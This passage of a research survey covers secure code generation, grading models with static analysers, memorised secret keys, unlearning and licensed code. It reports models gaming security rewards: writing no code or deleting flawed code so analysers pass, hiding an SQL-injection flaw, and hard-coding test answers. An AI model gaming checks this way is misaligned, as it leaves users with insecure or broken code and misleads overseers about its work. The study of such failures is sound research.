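| Llama-3.1-8B | CWEval | 13.6% | 16.8% | 15.9% | 17.4% |
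| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | CWEval | 16.8% | 20.1% | 19.2% | 19.7% |

Constrained decoding did better than steering on the benchmark its own creators designed, and slightly worse on CWEval. This fits its main limitation, which is that someone has to write suitable constraints for each kind of task, whereas a steering vector doesn't need them. Combining the two methods gave the highest rate in three of the four rows.

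DeepGuard adjusts the model's choice of tokens more gently. Huang and colleagues first train a small set of additional weights on pairs of vulnerable and secure programs, along with an analyser that reads the model's last four layers. When a user makes a request, the analyser gives the prompt a security score *s* between 0 and 1. Software then changes the model's score for every possible token:

new score = old score + (1 − *s*)*T*.

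*T* ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher for tokens that appeared more often in secure training programs than in vulnerable ones. If *s* is 0.3 and *T* is 1, the token's score rises by 0.7, which roughly doubles its odds relative to a token with a *T* of 0. In one example, this made the model more likely to write `subprocess`, which can run commands more safely than the alternative, and less likely to write the `f` that starts a Python string with inserted values.

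Huang and colleagues report that DeepGuard's secure-and-functional rate is 11.9% higher, in relative terms, than that of SVEN, which trains a prefix for secure code. Averaged over five models, the rate was 63.8% for the original models, 67.0% with SVEN and 74.8% with DeepGuard. Constrained decoding averaged 71.5% but beat DeepGuard on both DeepSeek models.

Most of DeepGuard's benefit seems to come from adjusting token scores rather than from the additional training. With the adjustment switched off, Seed-Coder-8B's secure-and-functional rate fell from 80.7% to 61.5%, about the same as the original model's.

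The adjustment also affects harmless code, because it penalises the same tokens wherever they appear. It lowered three models' first-attempt success rates on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, by 5 to 8 percentage points. The software sets the adjustment once, from the prompt, so it cannot account for dangers that arise later in the program. Updating the adjustment every 64 tokens increased generation time by 39%, and updating it after every token made generation about 35 times slower.

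## What goes wrong when one analyser both trains and grades a model?

The model's score can rise while its code remains just as easy to attack. Researchers often use the same static analyser to make a model's code safer and to measure the result, so flaws that the analyser can't detect go unnoticed at both steps.

An analyser can influence the code it later grades in several ways. For SafeCoder, He and colleagues used CodeQL both to select new training examples and to grade the trained model. PromSec's repair loop stops when Bandit finds no more weaknesses in a Python program, and Nazzal and Khreishah also used Bandit to measure the loop's success. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses Bandit in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training favours those with high rewards. Serious Bandit alarms lower the reward, and Bandit is also the main measure of security in the results.

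The problem is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it. An analyser's alarms may indicate the security of ordinary code fairly well but be less reliable for code from a model that has learned to avoid them.

### Three ways to clear an alarm

Suppose a model has to write a function that finds users by email domain, and an analyser has a single rule, which flags any database query built with a plus sign. The model's first attempt raises an alarm:

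```python
def find_users(cursor, domain):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE email LIKE '" + domain + "'"
    return cursor.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The model could clear the alarm by replacing the body of the function with any of these:

```python
# Fixed: the database receives the visitor's text separately
return cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email LIKE ?", (domain,)).fetchall()

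# Hidden: the same flaw, without a plus sign
return cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE email LIKE '{domain}'").fetchall()

# Empty: no query at all
return []
```

| Version | Analyser | SQL injection attack | Functional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Alarm | Succeeds | Passes |
| Fixed | No alarm | Fails | Passes |
| Hidden | No alarm | Succeeds | Passes |
| Empty | No alarm | Fails | Fails |

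The analyser gives the last three versions the same score, so training on that score does not favour the real fix. The empty version may be the easiest to learn. *PurpCode* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for secure answers learned to write no code, which always counted as secure. The researchers then gave the full reward only to secure answers that included code, and 0.8 to refusals without code, because the model still had to refuse malicious requests. That rule alone would still give `return []` the full reward.

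The score can also mislead when every repair is genuine. If the analyser detects 60% of a model's flaws and training fixes exactly those, its alarms fall to zero, but the other 40% of flaws remain. The model has improved, though much less than the score suggests.

### Three methods retested

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) retested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks with tests for both functionality and security. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) explains how annotators checked these tests. Each task has a secure program that passes all the tests and an insecure one that fails at least one security test.

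Tessa and colleagues scanned the methods' output with CodeQL and Bandit, asked GPT-4o whether the code was secure, and ran the tests. The table shows percentages of all the programs they requested, including those the methods failed to produce (21% for SVEN and 27% for SafeCoder).

| Method | Secure, according to CodeQL | Secure, according to Bandit | Secure, according to GPT-4o | Secure and functional, according to tests | Did not work |
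|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

CodeQL accepted between 7 and 22 times as many programs as the tests did. Broken programs explain much of the gap. CodeQL flagged only 1.5% of PromSec's programs, so it must have accepted nearly all of the 60% that did not work. In one of these, a function for reading data from a web request called a method that the request object did not have, so it crashed when the test ran it. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classified it as secure.

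CodeQL also accepted code with real flaws. *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) describes a function SVEN wrote that decodes a login token and loads it with `pickle`, which would run any code an attacker had hidden in it. The researchers believe CodeQL stopped tracking the untrusted data inside an error-handling block. Another possible reason is that the function receives the token as an argument, which CodeQL would not normally treat as untrusted.

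Circular training can't fully explain the gap. He and Vechev collected SVEN's training examples by hand, yet CodeQL accepted 11 times as many of SVEN's programs as the tests did. PromSec's repair loop used Bandit, but PromSec scored even higher with CodeQL, which was not part of the loop. In this experiment, failing to check whether programs worked seems to have mattered more than using the same analyser for training and grading.

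The low test results also need some caution. Tessa and colleagues did not test the models without the security methods, and the models (CodeGen, CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo) were old and weak. Some tests also reject sensible code. PromSec produced a script that generated a 2,048-bit encryption key, as the task required, but it failed because it did not define a function with the expected name. In the token task, the prompt specifies loading the token with pickle, but the test supplies a JSON token. The test also requires the function to return a particular English sentence if somebody has tampered with the token.

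The rates of 3.0% to 13.3% therefore probably underestimate how often the methods succeed. Tessa and colleagues also report a "consensus" rate for programs that pass every analyser and the tests. It is higher than the rate for the tests alone, which should be impossible, so the table omits it.

When the researchers reworded the prompts as a student's questions or reversed the security advice in them, the share of programs that passed the tests fell to between 1.3% and 4.8%, but CodeQL still accepted more than 99% of PromSec's programs.

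PromSec's score on Bandit, the analyser in its own loop, rose from 88% to 98% when the researchers scattered 200 lines of useless code through the input. It also rose with the other eight changes they tried, including adding comments that pointed out the vulnerabilities. They think messier input triggers more rounds of repair. They did not test whether the programs from these runs worked, so the extra rounds may have removed useful code as well as flaws.

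### Did the methods make the models worse?

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) compared protected models with unprotected ones in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, later retitled *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*. They tested SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec and CodeGuard+'s constrained decoding on five small open-weight models, leaving out PromSec for the one model that couldn't follow instructions. They also tried PromSec with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

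The models completed two sets of more than 1,100 Python tasks each. The researchers ran functional tests on every program and scanned it with CodeQL, Bandit and a third analyser, Bearer. They counted a program as secure only if none of the three flagged it.

CodeQL classified nearly all the programs as secure, even when the model had no protection, so its score had almost no room to improve. The other analysers gave much lower scores. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with SafeCoder, for example, 98.8% of programs passed CodeQL, 74.8% passed Bandit and 65.4% passed Bearer.

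The next table shows what PromSec did to GPT-3.5 Turbo's programs for BigCodeBench, one of the two sets of tasks.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm from CodeQL | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| No alarm from Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| No alarm from Bearer | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| Passes all functional tests | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| Passes all functional tests with no alarms | 32.2% | 24.5% |

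Bandit guides PromSec's loop, so a better Bandit score is expected. Bearer has no role in the loop, but the Bearer score rose by almost as much. A researcher who used Bearer as an independent check would have concluded that PromSec worked, even though it reduced the share of programs that were both functional and free of alarms. With GPT-4o, that share fell less, from 37.7% to 35.6%.

For the open-weight models, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec also generally lowered this combined rate on BigCodeBench. CodeGuard+ raised it for CodeLlama and Mistral, but another circularity in the evaluation helped. CodeGuard+ needs a list of weaknesses to prevent, and Dai and colleagues chose these from the ones the analysers flagged in the unprotected model's code, then used the same analysers to grade the code generated with CodeGuard+.

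To find out why programs stopped working, the researchers looked at DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's programs that were originally functional but insecure. SVEN turned 47% of these into broken programs that raised no alarms, compared with 43% for PromSec, 21% for CodeGuard+ and 14% for SafeCoder.

When Dai and colleagues read these broken programs, they found that the method had usually just deleted the flawed code. This was the cause in 92% of PromSec's cases, 75% of SVEN's, 68% of CodeGuard+'s and 60% of SafeCoder's. One CodeGuard+ program, a real counterpart of `return []`, kept only its imports and the line that declares the function. Five of SafeCoder's 20 programs still contained a vulnerability that all three analysers had missed.

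The methods also sometimes introduced flaws. Qwen2.5-Coder originally copied a spreadsheet safely by loading it and saving it under a new name. With CodeGuard+, it put the file names into a system command, so an attacker who chose a file name could run their own commands.

The researchers also checked about 40 of SVEN's programs by hand and judged 21 to be vulnerable. CodeQL had found only two of these, Bandit three and Bearer nine. The researchers' standard may be strict, since elsewhere they fault a program for running a user-supplied script, as the task required. Language models were no better as judges. Qwen2.5-72B found 20 of the 21 vulnerable programs but also flagged 18 of the 21 safe ones, and Llama 3.3-70B flagged every program.

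### Fewer alarms in working programs

Lunghi and colleagues found a similar gap, which broken code cannot explain because they counted only programs that worked. They tested four analyser-guided methods on three models, using the RiskyPy tasks. The share of working programs without alarms rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 percentage points. With GPT-5.1 as an independent judge of security, only two of the comparisons showed a significant improvement.

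Some of the other ten improvements may be real but too small to detect with 73 tasks. False alarms probably also explain part of the gap. About half of the analysers' alarms on RiskyPy were wrong, and a model that rewrites a safe line to clear a false alarm improves its score without making the program safer.

### The case for using analysers

Analysers remain popular because they can scan any program in a language they support, whereas the alternatives require somebody to write functional tests and attacks for each task. Analysers also give the same result every time, which makes methods easier to compare, and they can report weaknesses that a task's designer did not think of. A company that has just written an application can scan it the same day, without first having to develop exploits for it.

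Analysers are less convenient for reinforcement learning, which may need verdicts on very many programs. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) argues that analysers cover too few weaknesses, take too long and often require code that compiles. It instead trains a language model to detect vulnerabilities and uses the detector's verdicts as the reward. This covers more weaknesses, but the model being trained could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, just as it could exploit an analyser's.

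In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared an analyser with other sources of feedback. GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs for the CWEval benchmark and revised them over five rounds. In separate runs, its feedback came from the analyser CodeQL, a language model that read the code, attack tests written by a language model, or the researchers' own system, FALCON. The researchers measured progress by each source's own verdicts and by CWEval's functional and security tests, which none of the sources had access to.

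| Source of feedback | Gain by its own verdicts | Gain on the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Attack tests written by a language model | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |

CodeQL's feedback led to a small gain of 6.7 points, which the hidden tests confirmed. That is only about eight programs out of 119 tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the result suggests that optimising for an analyser's verdict need not do harm if the model can make real repairs. Feedback from the language model that read the code looked three times as effective when that model judged the results, but it produced no improvement on the hidden tests.

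FALCON's larger gain comes from running the code. A language model writes scripts that attack the program, but it doesn't have to predict what a secure program would do. Software runs each script, records what happens, and applies fixed rules to detect signs of a successful attack. If the rules are inconclusive, a language model judges the recording. Recordings are easier to judge than source code. GPT-5.2 was right about 88% of recordings but only 61% of programs when it read the code. FALCON also discards misleading attacks, such as a script that performs the dangerous operation itself and then attributes it to the program.

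Even so, FALCON's own verdicts showed eight points more improvement than the hidden tests did, so it still needs an independent measure of success.

Le and colleagues also used FALCON as a reward for training two small Qwen models. The models did better on hidden tests with this reward than with one based on static analysis or one based on a learned judge. They did better still when FALCON was combined with either of the other rewards, so the static analyser provided some useful guidance that FALCON alone did not.

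### How well the remedies work

The easiest remedy is to grade the model with a different analyser from the one used in training. This can reveal a hidden flaw if the second analyser has a rule for it. In the email example, an analyser that recognises Python's inserted values would flag the hidden version. But it would accept the empty one, as Bearer evidently accepted many of PromSec's broken programs. Adding more analysers means fewer missed flaws but more false alarms, and it still doesn't detect missing functionality.

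Exploits are much better at finding hidden flaws. The SQL injection attack succeeds against the hidden version whatever syntax the model uses for the query. Researchers can now run such tests on a large scale with *SECODEPLT*, which offers more than 5,900 samples in Python, Java and C/C++, with test cases and working attacks. However, exploits reveal only the flaws that somebody has prepared an attack for, and a program that does nothing also passes every exploit test.

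Joint tests of functionality and security solve that last problem, because the same program has to pass both. In their paper on pitfalls, Tessa and colleagues cite results from the CodeGuard+ benchmark, where 71.9% of SVEN's programs were secure but only 29.1% were also functional. The security half of that benchmark still relies on analysers, so the true rate could be lower. BaxBench uses a stronger combination of functional tests and exploits. *SecureVibeBench* (2026) adds static analysis to tests that run the code, which may catch weaknesses that the prepared attacks miss. In the email example, only the fixed version passes both the functional test and the attack.

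A model can also learn to pass joint tests without solving the task. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) describes models that earn rewards by hard-coding the answers that a test expects. A model trained on one small test for `find_users` could write code that returns the right three users without querying the database. That code would pass the functional test, and the attack would fail.

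Researchers therefore need to keep some tests, preferably for different tasks, out of the training data and the repair loop. Those tests become less useful if researchers also use them to choose between versions of a method, as Yan and Yao did when they set DuoSteer's strength.

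## Should memorised credentials be unlearned or scanned for?

The service that issued a leaked key can cancel it, which makes every copy useless, including any that a model has memorised. For most credentials, scanning and cancelling therefore protect the owner better than unlearning does. The case for unlearning is stronger for personal data, which nobody can cancel, although compressing or retraining the model can bring unlearned data back.

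### Where secrets in generated code come from

A coding agent that needs a key for a configuration file could fill in a stranger's key from its training data. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all reproduced keys that also appear in public GitHub code, though the study did not test whether the keys still worked. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that code models produce both memorised keys and invented ones in the right format.

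The agent could also copy a key that the user supplied, either in the conversation or in the project's files. *WildCode Revisited* found real keys in 111 chatbot conversations, and the user had provided the key in 84 of them. Unlearning cannot prevent this kind of leak because the key was never in the model's weights.

The most widely quoted figures on AI and leaked secrets do not separate these two sources. In 2026, GitGuardian reported that 3.2% of public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) made with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian sells secret scanners, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

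The 3.2% includes every secret in a commit, whether the model memorised it or the developer pasted it in. Many of the leaks probably involved developers' own keys. Leaked keys for AI services rose by 81% in 2025, to about 1.28 million, and a newly issued key cannot be in the training data of an older model. GitGuardian also notes that popular guides for connecting tools to models often include instructions to put keys directly into configuration files. The figures also don't show that Claude Code caused the difference, since its users may build more applications that need keys.

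Finally, an agent that sets up a new database may make up a password for it. *Vibe Password Generation*, by the security company Irregular, tested recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini and found that all of them generate weak passwords, and that coding agents tend to use such passwords without the developer's knowledge. According to TechSpot, Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords in a batch of 50, and one of them appeared 18 times.

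Unlearning that string would not help much, because the model would probably replace it with another predictable one. A better fix is to have the agent call a random number generator. Of the three sources, unlearning can affect only the training data.

### How researchers measure memorisation

*Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of how well a model has memorised a text. The simpler one, memorisation accuracy, is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly given all the real tokens before each one.

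Their example is the 12-token line "This file is part of EasyBuild created by the HPC team." The first token has no preceding context to predict it from, so the model makes 11 predictions. It correctly predicts "is", "part", "of", "by", "the" and "team", so its memorisation accuracy is 6/11, or 54.5%.

But the model got both names wrong, predicting "PyGithub" instead of "EasyBuild" and "VSC" instead of "HPC". Its correct predictions were common words it could have guessed. Chu and colleagues therefore compare each score with the model's average on code it has never seen, which was 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They treat a text as forgotten if its score is no higher than this average.

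That threshold is lenient for keys. Apart from a fixed prefix, a key is a random string, so a model that was not trained on it should predict almost none of it. A model that still gets 40% of a key's tokens right has probably not unlearned it.

Measuring memorisation accuracy also involves giving the model the correct text again after every mistake. For the second measure, extraction likelihood, the model continues from each point in the text without correction. The score is the average share of short sequences in the model's output, such as three tokens in a row, that also occur in the real continuation. In the example, it is only 10.9%. This measure is closer to the practical risk, because a user receives the model's uncorrected continuation, and a key with one wrong character does not work.

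Chu and colleagues scanned 5.3 million samples of Python code that developers use to train models and found that about 18% contained sensitive data, such as email addresses, network addresses and keys. Two small models had memorised sensitive data from about 7% of all the samples, as measured by memorisation accuracy.

### How secret scanners work

Keys in a fixed format are easy to find, but a rule for the format also matches dummy keys in documentation.

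For secrets with no fixed format, many scanners measure how random a string looks. They often use Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of the string made up of each character. A string of eight identical characters has an entropy of 0 bits per character, while a string of eight different ones has an entropy of 3.

Entropy depends only on how often each character occurs, so it cannot distinguish a random string from ordinary words. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of `ThisIsAReallyLongString`, which scores about 4.1 bits, almost the same as a random-looking string of 47 characters. Scanners also raise false alarms for GitHub's long, random commit identifiers.

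Some scanners avoid such false alarms by checking with the issuing service whether a key works. But a scanner cannot test a password for a company's internal database without access to it. GitGuardian reports that companies that deal only with verified secrets miss 46% of the critical ones.

### How many secrets scanners find

Basak and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of secret scanners. They ran nine of them on 818 public repositories containing 15,084 labelled secrets, many of them copies of the same secret. They calculated recall both as the share of copies that a scanner reported in the right place and as the share of distinct secrets that it found anywhere in the repository.

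| Scanner (2023) | Precision | Recall, every copy | Recall, anywhere in the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 75% | 3% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 86% | 88% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 31% | 52% |

GitHub's scanner missed most secrets, but its alarms were usually correct. Gitleaks found far more secrets, and more than half of its alarms were false. The paper's text gives GitHub's recall as 6%, which matches neither figure in its results table. The 36% figure is more relevant to generated code, where one alarm is enough to stop a key.

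Results also varied by type of secret. Gitleaks found 99% of the private encryption keys, 75% of the API keys and 41% of the database addresses. It found 85% of the 60 different passwords, while the other eight scanners found between 8% and 57%. These figures may be too high, because the benchmark's candidate secrets were collected using 761 search patterns. A password that fits no pattern would be missing from the benchmark, and the scanners would not flag it either.

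These results are mainly of historical interest because the scanners have since changed. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) tested later versions of Gitleaks and TruffleHog alongside a scanner Mishra wrote. The test used 400 artificial keys, 40 for each of ten types. Gitleaks found 80% or 90% of the keys, depending on how realistic they were, TruffleHog found 60%, and Mishra's scanner found all of them.

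None of these differences was statistically significant. Each scanner found either all the keys of a type or none, so the 400 keys amount to only ten independent observations. TruffleHog was at a disadvantage because it looks for related credentials together, such as the two halves of an Amazon key pair. In a related test, its detection rate rose from 67% for isolated keys to 83% for keys in a realistic settings file. Mishra ran TruffleHog without live verification, which needs a network connection.

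The most useful finding is that Gitleaks missed every key of six types when the key came directly before a comma, a closing bracket or an `&` sign. Its rules for these types list the characters that may follow a key, and the list leaves those three out. Most keys in source code are in quotation marks, which the rules allow, so the greater danger is a key inside a web address, such as `?key=SECRET&next=1`. A company can find such gaps by testing its scanner with the same key in several positions.

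False alarms were rare in ordinary code. In three established Python projects, Mishra's scanner raised 10, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27.

### Making a model forget a key

The simplest form of unlearning is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the standard loss instead of lowering it, as ordinary training does. The loss is *L* = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the text, so reducing *p* from 0.9 to 0.01 raises *L* from about 0.1 to 4.6.

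Gradient ascent increases a loss that has no upper limit, so the developer has to stop training before it does too much damage to the rest of the model. Applying it to a whole file also makes the model less likely to write the ordinary code around a memorised key, which it needs for other programs.

Chu and colleagues' method, CodeEraser, treats the secret and the surrounding code differently. Their example is this line:

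```python
user_config = {'email': 'daniel@gmail.com', 'password': 'ABC'}
```

A scanner called detect-secrets identifies the sensitive parts, here the email address and the password. CodeEraser then trains the model to minimise

−*L*(secret) + 0.5 *L*(surrounding code) + 0.1 *D*.

The first term makes the secret less likely, and the second keeps the rest of the line likely. *D* compares the model's predictions before and after unlearning, and is lower when they stay the same on unrelated code and change on the secret. The researchers chose the weights 0.5 and 0.1 by experiment.

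CodeEraser was tested on five models, usually with 32 samples to forget at a time, and each experiment was repeated five times. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the largest of the five. The constrained version of gradient ascent uses *D* but still applies to whole files.

| Method | Memorisation accuracy on the secrets | HumanEval, first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.3% | 61.1% |
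| Gradient ascent | 24.2% | 40.7% |
| Constrained gradient ascent | 16.6% | 48.5% |
| CodeEraser | 8.5% | 61.7% |

CodeEraser reduced memorisation by 93.89%, averaged over memorisation accuracy and three versions of extraction likelihood. The model kept 99.00% of its HumanEval performance according to the paper's introduction, or 99.99% according to its results table. Unlearning took an average of 46.88 seconds per sample, or about 25 minutes for all 32, and needed around 200 gigabytes of GPU memory.

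The other models did worse on one measure or the other. CodeGen-350M still predicted 45% of the secrets' tokens correctly, which counts as forgotten only because the threshold for that model was 49%. CodeParrot, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost about 11% of its HumanEval performance.

CodeEraser may also be hard to use on a large scale. CodeParrot's performance stayed stable when the researchers removed up to 128 samples at once but declined noticeably at 256 and 512. Removing everything a model had memorised might mean erasing hundreds of thousands of samples. At 46.88 seconds each, 370,000 samples would take more than six months, though larger batches might be faster.

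Gu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning*, tested larger models with up to 34 billion parameters. They invented 500 people and wrote code-completion tasks that asked for these people's details, such as passwords and addresses. Five experts checked whether each answer contained sensitive information. After gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on code to be retained, CodeLlama-34B's leak rate fell from 32.7% to 5.0%, while its coding score fell by only 1.2 percentage points. CodeQwen-7B's leak rate fell from 23.3% to between 5.0% and 7.2%, depending on the method.

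The remaining leaks were more likely to include details that the task had not asked for, such as a phone number in response to a request for a password. With the best method for CodeQwen-7B, these indirect leaks rose from 52% to 67% of all leaks. The paper's figures imply that indirect leaks nonetheless fell from about 12% of all answers to 3%, although Gu, Qu and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes such leaks more likely. Because the people were fictional, the rates may not match those for data from a model's original training.

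### Does the forgotten data come back?

Chu and colleagues tested CodeEraser by looking at the model's most likely predictions immediately after unlearning. Other experiments show that data can seem forgotten in such a test and still reappear. Those experiments used ordinary text rather than keys in code, so they show what could go wrong with CodeEraser but not how often it would.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can recover data it was trained to unlearn. *Leak@k* (2025) generates several partly random answers to each question and scores the most revealing one. For one unlearning method, NPO, the score rose from 0.21 with a single answer to 0.75 with 128. Much of this increase came from lucky guesses, since the score of a model retrained without the data also rose, from 0.17 to 0.62. But the remaining gap suggests that the unlearned model retained some of the data. A random key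 is almost impossible to guess, so any correct answer would be strong evidence of memorisation.

Compression can also undo unlearning. Users often compress a model to 4 bits per weight so it fits on a smaller computer, which leaves only 16 possible values for each weight. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.48. Both numbers round to 0.5, so the compressed model loses the change. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), unlearned models retained about 13% of the original model's knowledge of a set of news articles, but 54% after compression to 4 bits.

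*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods. None combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to 4-bit compression, though 8-bit compression was harmless. Unlearning that survives 4-bit compression may still be possible. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method whose effects mostly survived it, although the method made the model somewhat less useful.

Further training can also bring back unlearned information, even if the new data is harmless. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten fictional authors, then trained it on questions about other authors' names. These questions had the same wording as the ones about the forgotten names, and training on them brought those names back. Training on questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces or jobs had less effect, even when the questions included the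 authors' names.

The similar wording therefore seems to have mattered more than the subject. That could be a problem for credentials, because configuration files tend to look alike. If a company trained an unlearned model on its own harmless configuration files, the model might again output a stranger's key, although Yoon and colleagues did not test this. They found that rewording the data in several ways before unlearning made the forgetting more durable.

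### Why not cancel or block the key?

CodeEraser needs the exact text of each secret and its position in the training data. A developer with that list can report the keys to the services that issued them, and once a service cancels a key, no copy of it works. Unlearning changes only one model and does nothing about the original repository, other companies' models or people who have already copied the key. All the keys that Zhao and colleagues recovered had public matches on GitHub, so an attacker could have found them without a model.

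Unlearning also relies on a scanner to find the credentials, so if detect-secrets misses a key in the training data, CodeEraser will not remove it. An output scanner could miss the same key, but the provider can update the scanner's rules in minutes without retraining the model.

The strongest objection is that owners often fail to cancel their keys. GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026, so telling people that a key has leaked is evidently not enough. Only the owner or the issuing service can cancel a key, not the model's developer.

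A provider that hosts its own model can still block the keys without the owners' help. It can store a hash of each key, from which nobody can feasibly recover a long random string, and compare it with hashes of the keys in the model's output. A simpler rule would replace any string in a known key format with a placeholder unless the user supplied it, since a model seldom has a good reason to write a complete key that the user did not provide. The provider would then need no list of memorised keys, and the rule would also catch invented ones.

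A determined user could get around this filter by asking the model to write the key backwards or with spaces between the characters. Unlearning would help to the extent that the model had really forgotten the key. But this user is looking for other people's keys, and could also search public code. The filter is sufficient for an ordinary developer who receives a stranger's key by accident.

Unlearning is more useful if the public copy of a key has disappeared. If a developer deletes a repository but forgets to cancel the key in it, a model trained on that repository may be one of the easiest places to find the key. The same applies if the training data included private code. Cancelling the key is still the better remedy, but unlearning could reduce the risk until the owner does so.

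### Data that nobody can cancel

Personal data is the clearest exception to this argument. A service can replace a leaked key, but a person cannot change their date of birth and may not want to move because their address has leaked. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also gives people a right to request deletion of their personal data, and Chu and colleagues developed CodeEraser partly to handle such requests.

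An output filter works less well here. It could block a particular email address, but blocking a common name or a date would interfere with harmless code. It would also have to recognise personal details that the user had not asked for, like those in Gu, Qu and colleagues' experiment. Unlearning can reduce such leaks without a rule for each detail. However, the results of Gu, Qu and colleagues and those of Chu and colleagues show only that the models reproduce the data less often, not that it is gone.

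Scanners do not reliably find passwords that lack a fixed format, and a filter that blocked an ordinary word would raise many false alarms. Hashing the blocked passwords would give little protection, because an attacker can guess common passwords and compare the hashes. But unlearning also requires somebody to find the password first, and an owner who reports a password can usually change it. Unlearning would therefore mainly help with a password that the owner cannot easily change, such as one built into thousands of devices already sold.

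The third exception is models with downloadable weights. Anyone can run one without the developer's filter, so the only remaining protections are cancelling the secret and changing the weights. Cancelling is still enough for a working key, but a home address can't be cancelled, so the developer has to change the weights. *UNBIND* (2026) suppresses memorised programs by steering the model as it runs, which leaves the weights unchanged, so a user could switch it off.

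Unlearning is also least dependable for open-weight models. Users often compress these models to 4 bits or train them further, and both can bring unlearned data back. The developer also cannot recall copies that people downloaded before the unlearning. Before releasing such a model, the developer should test it after compression and after further training on similar files, sampling many answers to each prompt.

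Removing the secrets before training is better still, and the scanner that would produce the list for unlearning can find them. This takes little extra work if the developer has not yet trained the model. For a finished model, Chu and colleagues cite estimates of 900 to 1,800 GPU-days for retraining, compared with about 0.001 for unlearning, so unlearning may be the only practical way to deal with personal data that the scanner missed.

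## Should copied licensed code be unlearned or filtered out?

Licensed code can often appear in a user's program as long as the user follows the licence's conditions, whereas a stranger's secret key never should. If a provider hosts its own model, filtering is therefore the better first defence, because the filter can show the user the licence instead of only blocking the code. Unlearning is more useful when a rights holder wants a particular program kept out of the model's output, or when people can download the model and run it without a filter.

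### Why a text match does not settle the legal question

An open-source licence lets anyone copy a program on certain conditions. Under the Apache License 2.0, as *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises it, anyone who redistributes the code must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and document their changes. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also require anyone who distributes a derived work to license it on the same terms. If a model reproduces such a program without its notices, a user may ship the copy without meeting the conditions, and therefore without permission. Courts enforce these licences. In 2024, the Paris Court of Appeal awarded damages against the telecoms company Orange for violating the GPL.

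A text match does not prove a breach. Copyright protects a programmer's expression of an idea, not the idea itself, and two people can write the same short function independently. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a US court compared two programs only after setting aside the parts dictated by efficiency or outside constraints. A bank's required payment format is one such constraint, and code that sends payments in that format will look similar whoever writes it.

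A low similarity score does not prove independence either. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings, released a version rewritten with a coding agent and changed the licence from copyleft to the permissive MIT licence. The original author objected. The maintainer replied that JPlag, a plagiarism detector, had found at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and the previous one.

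In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rewrite six copyleft Python projects from the ground up. The agents could see the original code, yet 42 of the 54 rewrites scored below 25% on JPlag, a code-similarity tool, and six scored below 5%. Scores also varied widely between identical runs. In 7 of 18 combinations of project and agent, three runs with the same prompt fell on both sides of the 25% line. The researchers leave open the legal question of whether these rewrites are derived works, but a filter that looks for matching text would miss many of them.

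*LiCoEval* (2025) tested 14 models for "striking similarity" to existing code, a stricter standard than ordinary similarity because it is meant to rule out independent creation. Even the best-performing models produced strikingly similar code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. Most models also failed to give accurate licence information, especially for copyleft code, so asking a model where its code came from is not a reliable check. Those models are now old, but the audit by Wu and colleagues still found verbatim copies in code from frontier models.

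### How Copilot's filter works

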